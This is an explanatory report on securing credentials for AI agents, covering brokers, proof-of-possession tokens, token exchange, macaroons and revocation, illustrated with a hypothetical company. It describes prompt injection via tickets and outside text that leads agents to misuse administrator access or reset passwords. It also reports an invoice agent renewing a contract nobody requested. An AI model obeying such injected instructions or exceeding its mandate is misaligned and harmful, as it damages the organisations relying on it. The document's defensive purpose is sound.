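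California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested the allegations, and the figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. Because it counts incidents in OpenAI's tests, a company like Larkfield can't use it to estimate how often it would lose control of its own agents.

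## Giving agents access without giving them reusable tokens

The credentials on the message board in the OpenAI incident worked for any agent that copied them. A company can avoid this by keeping tokens away from its agents, issuing tokens that fail when anyone else uses them, or giving each agent a token with very few permissions. Message filters and sandboxes are still useful, but they have less to protect if agents hold nothing worth copying.

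### How a credential broker handles a request

A credential broker keeps the token and adds it to each request the agent sends. Suppose Larkfield puts a broker between its support agent and the help desk. When a customer asks about ticket 4417, the agent sends a request for the ticket without the token, and the broker adds the token before passing the request to the help desk.

1. The model writes down the name of a connector, "help desk", and the details of the request: look up ticket 4417.
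2. The harness sends both to the broker and proves which agent is asking.
3. The broker checks that the support agent may use this connector and that the request is going to the help desk's own address.
4. The broker adds the token and sends the request.
5. The help desk checks the token as usual and replies. The broker returns the reply to the harness, which puts it into the model's context.

The agent never has the token, so it can't paste the token into a message or save it in the common folder. An intruder who takes over the support agent can send requests through the broker while they control the agent, but they can't copy the token and use it from their own computer. In terms of the take-grant model, a message between two agents no longer transfers access rights.

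An agent can still obtain a secret by asking the hosting service to create a new key. The service normally returns the key in its reply, and a broker that protects only its own tokens will pass it on to the agent. Larkfield would have to block such requests or have the broker store the new key instead of passing it on.

### The test of Corvic's broker

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker their own company sells. They ran code in the product's sandbox with one connector at a time, either to GitHub or to FRED, an economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

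They carried out 16 probes in seven areas and wrote down the secure result for each one in advance. All 16 passed. The main findings were:

- GitHub accepted a request that needed a login, although the code that sent it contained no token.
- The code found no token in its 20 environment variables, in its own prepared request or in 12 places where programs often store credentials.
- Three "echo" services, which send back whatever they receive, returned no token. OpenAI's API rejected a request because it came without a login, so the broker hadn't attached the GitHub token to a request for another company.
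- Two addresses where cloud servers can get credentials for themselves didn't respond.

The successful GitHub request is important because a sandbox with no network connection would have passed most of the other probes too.

The FRED connector failed because its settings made the broker send the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the web address. FRED rejected the request, and no key leaked. Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so this failure doesn't lower the security score of 16 out of 16. It could still lead to a leak, because an engineer whose connector fails may paste the key into the chat instead. Larkfield's hosting key leaked in much the same way.

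In the test, code in this sandbox couldn't find or divert a token by the obvious routes. The test doesn't show what happens when a permitted site redirects a request to another address, or when an intruder controls the permitted site. Kenney and colleagues also didn't verify how the product encrypts stored tokens or separates its customers. These gaps matter because a broker holds many tokens in one place, as Drift did.

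### Why broad permissions remain a risk

Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats with and without a broker. They scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, so the highest possible rating is 25.

| Threat | Without a broker | With a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Outside text redirects the agent | 25 | 12 |
| A token goes to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
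| Code finds a token where it runs | 20 | 4 |
| A connector has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Someone reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or error messages reveal a token | 16 | 8 |
| A connector has the wrong settings | 9 | 6 |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments about their own product, not measurements. They are most useful for comparing the threats with one another.

The rating for pasted secrets falls sharply because users no longer need to paste them, but the rating for broad permissions barely falls. A broker changes who holds the token, not what the token permits. If the deployment agent's token permits deleting the production database, a deletion request sent through the broker will still succeed.

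Kenney and colleagues say prompt injection is the other threat that declines least, although its rating drops by more than half in their table. Their description is probably more accurate than the rating, because a broker stops a hostile instruction from extracting the token, but the agent is just as likely to follow the instruction.

They recommend separate tokens for reading and writing, and fixed rules outside the model that check each request's address, action and user. They would also require a person's approval for transfers, deletions, bulk exports and changes to permissions. Larkfield could put some of these rules in the broker, since every request passes through it.

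### Short lifetimes and named recipients

Some agents will still hold tokens, for example because a service comes with its own login program. In those cases, Larkfield can make a copied token less useful.

The simplest way to limit reuse is to issue tokens with a short lifetime. Someone who copies a one-hour token at a random moment has an average of 30 minutes left to use it, compared with 30 seconds for a one-minute token. Short lifetimes help only if the secret used to get new tokens is harder to copy than the tokens themselves, which was not true of the client secret in the five-minute theft from Azure Key Vault.

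Naming the recipient in a token limits where a copy works. If a token names the help desk as its audience, the support mailbox should reject it. An intruder who has taken over the help desk then can't use tokens collected there on Larkfield's other systems. Anyone who steals a help-desk token can still use it at the help desk.

### Proof of possession, step by step

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) consider named recipients too cumbersome for many companies. Their standard, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449), instead ties a token to a pair of cryptographic keys. The program keeps the private key and signs messages with it, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures.

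Suppose that Larkfield's sales agent wants to read the sales database.

1. The agent's harness creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. It asks the authorization server for an access token and attaches a proof, which is a short signed message containing the public key.
3. The authorization server issues a token that is tied to this public key, for example by including a fingerprint of the key.
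4. For each request to the database, the harness signs a new proof. It contains the address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
5. The database checks the signature, compares the key with the one tied to the token, and compares the other details with the request. If anything doesn't match, it refuses.

If the sales agent pastes this token into a message, the support agent can't use it because it can't sign the proof. An old proof is of little use because it works for only one address and one type of request, and Fett and colleagues advise services to accept it for no more than seconds or minutes. A service can also store each proof's unique number and reject repeats.

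If a program has no login of its own, the authorization server must also tie the refresh token to the key. Other programs already have to use their own login each time they renew a token. If the sales agent saved a complete OAuth response in the common folder, as in the earlier example, someone who copied only that file could not use either token.

This protection depends on where the private key is stored. If the key is in a file that the agent can read, the agent may paste it along with the token. A hardware security module can keep the key from being copied, but Fett and colleagues acknowledge that hostile code inside the program can still request signatures while the program is online. The code can also prepare proofs with future dates and send them elsewhere for later use. A service can prevent the use of these future-dated proofs by requiring every proof to include a recent, unpredictable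 value from the service.

DPoP wouldn't stop the stranger's malicious project at Larkfield from creating a second hosting key. The project runs under the deployment agent's account, so it could get the signatures it needs.

DPoP also needs support from each connected system. A service that supports it must reject a DPoP token that arrives without a proof, but a service without DPoP support will probably accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. Larkfield would have to check all fifteen systems. DPoP applies to OAuth tokens, so it doesn't protect ordinary API keys.

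### Token exchange

When an agent works for a particular person, its token should permit no more than that person's request needs. Suppose Maria, who manages customer accounts at Larkfield, asks the finance agent whether a customer has paid an invoice. Giving the agent a copy of Maria's login would let it do everything she can do.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to trade one token for another, usually narrower one.

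1. Maria's request reaches the finance agent with a token that identifies her but doesn't work at the ledger.
2. The finance agent sends this token to the authorization server, together with a token that identifies the agent itself. It asks for permission to read invoices.
3. The server decides whether this agent may act for Maria. Her token can name a party that is authorized to do so.
4. The server issues a new token, and the agent presents it to the ledger.

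The new token could contain these fields:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| sub | Maria | the person for whom the agent acts |
| act | finance agent | the party that is acting |
| aud | ledger | the only system that should accept the token |
| scope | read invoices | the permitted action |
| exp | 60 seconds after issue | the end of its life |

The ledger can now apply Maria's limits as well as the agent's, and it can log both names. This reduces the confused deputy problem. If the sales agent forwards a prospect's demand for a refund, the finance agent needs a token from an employee who is allowed to approve refunds, which the prospect can't supply.

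Token exchange gives weaker protection when the employee an agent acts for has wide permissions. In AppOmni's test at ServiceNow, the agents acted for an administrator, and a hidden instruction led them to misuse the administrator's access. Token exchange would have helped there only if the server had issued a token limited to categorising tickets.

The standard also allows impersonation, where the new token names only Maria, so the agent's calls to the ledger look the same as hers. This happens when the agent sends no token of its own in step 2. A company that wants both names in its logs has to require agents to send one.

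Jones and colleagues point out other limits. An exchange normally leaves the original token valid, and revoking the original doesn't automatically revoke the new one. If the server doesn't check which program is asking, a thief can trade a stolen token for others. A request for three permissions at four services asks for all twelve combinations, which can give the requester more access than anyone intended.

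Longer chains are harder to control. If the support agent passes Maria's question to the finance agent, the token can list both agents, but Jones and colleagues allow the ledger to base access only on Maria and the current agent. The ledger can't refuse a request on the grounds that it was handled earlier by an agent that reads strangers' emails.

Two proposals address such chains. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing standards lack a consistent way to show that an agent is acting for a user. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six formats for recording and checking the whole chain. Both are drafts, so different companies' systems can't yet be expected to use the same format.

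### Macaroons

With token exchange, an agent has to contact the authorization server for each narrower token. A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting a server. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design for cloud services.

A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions and a signature. The service that issues it has a secret key K. It calculates the signature with HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. Each signature then serves as the key for the next:

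s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "test servers only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only")

The macaroon includes only the latest signature. Someone who holds s₁ can add "read only" and calculate s₂. Someone who receives s₂ can add further conditions but can't recover s₁, so they can't remove "read only". The service has K, so it can recalculate the whole chain and check that the request meets every condition.

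Suppose Larkfield's hosting service accepted macaroons and the coding agent needed a log from a test server. The deployment agent could add the restrictions "test servers only", "read only" and "until 15:00" to a copy of its own macaroon and send that copy to the coding agent. If the coding agent then posted the copy in a public bug report, a stranger could read test data until 15:00 but couldn't copy a production disk.

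A condition can also require fresh confirmation from another service, for example that a person has approved the request. If each confirmation were valid for only a few seconds, Larkfield could cut off access by having that service stop issuing them.

Macaroons are still bearer tokens, so a copy works for anyone who meets its conditions. The deployment agent also has to add the conditions before it shares the macaroon. If its model pastes the original into a message, the recipient gets everything the original permits, so the harness, rather than the model, should add the conditions.

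Birgisson and colleagues note the further drawback that only the issuing service can check an HMAC-based macaroon. Madden (2024) adds that macaroons have no formal standard, although they can use common OAuth fields, such as scope and expiry, as conditions. Larkfield would probably have to limit macaroons to systems it builds itself.

### A separate identity for each agent

If all five Larkfield agents use one account, the hosting log can't show which of them copied a disk, and blocking the account stops all five. OpenAI recommends giving agents identities separate from employees' identities. It also recommends recording the software behind the agent, the running program, the task and the session. The company can then create a token for each task and exchange it for short-lived tokens that each work at only one system.

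An agent needs to prove its identity to a broker or an authorization server. OpenAI suggests workload identity federation, in which the platform that runs the agent confirms which program is making the request. The authorization server accepts this confirmation and issues a short-lived token. This avoids storing a password with the agent, where it would be one more secret that could leak.

An intruder who runs code in the agent's environment may be able to get the same confirmation. The two cloud addresses in Kenney and colleagues' test can supply this kind of identity, so it mattered that the sandboxed code couldn't reach them.

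### Revocation and old copies

With separate identities, Larkfield can block one agent and let the other four continue. It can also disable a connector in the broker, which stops new requests through that connector. Like stopping an agent, disabling a connector doesn't cancel tokens issued earlier, so responders have to track those tokens too.

A broker doesn't remove the copies that agents made before the company installed it. If Larkfield simply moves its old hosting key into the broker, the copies in the chat, the log, the script and the agent's note will still work. A safer order would be:

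1. List each token's owner, scope, expiry date and the programs that use it.
2. Create a new token with a narrower scope and give it only to the broker.
3. Switch the agents to the connector and check that it works.
4. Revoke the old token at the service that issued it.
5. Look for keys or accounts that someone may have created with the old token.
6. Delete the remaining copies.

Companies can delete the copies last because they are harmless once the service rejects the old token. Checking the connector before revoking the token avoids an outage like the one the FRED settings could have caused. Kenney and colleagues also advise companies to rehearse revocation and to test whether tokens renew and expire as planned.

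### MCP, A2A, OWASP and NIST

The rules for connecting agents have become stricter. The June 2025 edition, Model Context Protocol (2025), introduced a requirement that the agent's side name the MCP server it wants a token for, to keep malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. The November edition, Model Context Protocol (2025), added a way for a program to start with few permissions and ask for more when it needs them. The edition of 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026), keeps the naming requirement and the rule that servers accept only tokens issued for them.

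Naming the MCP server helps only if the authorization server supports it. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires authorization servers to follow OAuth 2.1, a draft update of OAuth, but leaves most other implementation details to their operators. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reports that developers still often omit both the server's name and the check on it.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, points out that refresh tokens become more important because agents can keep working long after the user's initial request. An agent that works through the night needs either a refresh token or a broker that renews its access. A stolen refresh token would be more useful to a thief than any single access token.

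Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents from different companies, relies on ordinary web logins. Each agent publishes a card that lists the login methods it accepts. The caller obtains its credentials separately and sends them in the request's header, and the receiving agent's operator decides what the caller may do. The credentials stay outside the message that the receiving model reads, but a model can still write some other token into that message.

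OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and NIST, the US standards institute, offer companies voluntary advice. According to Kenney and colleagues, OWASP's 2025 guidance advises developers to handle privileged operations in ordinary code, keep tokens away from the model, grant minimal scopes and run tools with the user's own permissions. Running tools this way is safest when the user has few permissions, as the ServiceNow test showed. The first entry in OWASP's list of MCP risks covers mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets.

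NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI distinguishes hostile instructions that a user types from those hidden in outside material. OpenAI's guide also refers to newer work on agents, including NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and an OWASP list of risks for 2026. According to the guide, many existing frameworks are still being extended to cover agents.

### What companies do in practice

Two security vendors have published figures suggesting that many companies are far from using these designs. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies in May and June 2026. Among developers, 40% gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets, and about a quarter wrote credentials directly into scripts or settings files. At about four in ten organisations, agents reached data nobody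 had approved for them.

A third of the developers who use agents said their company had had a security incident involving non-human identities with too much access. These identities can include ordinary automated accounts, so the figure doesn't show how many incidents involved agents. It is also self-reported, and 1Password has a commercial interest in the finding because it is building a credential broker.

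In the survey, one network administrator also described a major outage that occurred because an agent was using an expired credential. The company had almost no logs for non-human accounts, so it took a long time to find the cause. Short-lived credentials need automatic renewal and an alert when renewal fails.

Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* gives figures from Token Security, which sells products for managing agents' identities. Token Security found that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used but still had working credentials. It also found that chatbots used hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth for 51% of their actions in outside systems. If the first figure is typical, companies could revoke many credentials without disrupting work.

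### Which risks each design lowers at Larkfield

| Design | Risk that it lowers | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Credential broker | an engineer pastes the hosting key into the coding agent's chat | the deployment agent deletes a server through its connector |
| Short lifetime | a token in the common folder works for months | a thief uses it within minutes |
| Named recipient | an intruder at the help desk tries the support agent's token on the mailbox | the intruder uses it at the help desk |
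| Proof of possession | the support agent uses a token that the deployment agent pasted into a message | hostile code on the deployment agent's server requests signatures |
| Token exchange | the finance agent pays a refund that no employee with the right to approve it has requested | a manager who may approve refunds passes on a false claim |
| Macaroon | the coding agent gets the whole hosting account in order to read one log | the deployment agent shares its macaroon before narrowing it |
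| Separate identities | an investigator can't tell which agent copied a disk | an intruder acts under the name of the agent that they control |

Larkfield would probably gain most from starting with the broker and narrower scopes. Together they would prevent most token copying and limit what a hostile request can do, and they work even with services that accept only API keys. An intruder who took over the support agent would then have direct access to three systems, instead of every system whose token was in the agent's context.

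### Permitted but harmful actions

None of these designs can check whether a permitted action should be taken. Itamar Apelblat, the head of Token Security, describes a ticket from someone who claims to be locked out of an administrator's account and asks for a password reset. One agent reads the ticket, copies the account number, and passes the task to a second agent, which is permitted to reset any user's password and resets the administrator's.

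The first agent assumes that another part of the system will check the sender, and the second trusts the request because it comes from another agent. No agent leaks a token, so token protections would not stop the reset. A broker would attach the right token, a DPoP proof would be valid, and the log would show a trusted agent doing its normal job. The account system could prevent the mistaken reset by requiring the customer to confirm it through an address already on file.

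Such actions appear to be common, though the evidence again comes from a vendor. In 1Password's survey, 47% of developers said an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions in a web page, document, email or tool result.

An agent can also make this kind of mistake without being deceived. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to expire and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody has asked it to commit the company to a new contract.

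Larkfield could let its finance agent pay only invoices that match an existing order, up to a fixed amount, and have the payment service enforce both limits. An employee would then have to approve any refund, renewal or change to a supplier's bank details, and should see the amount, the recipient and the original request before deciding.
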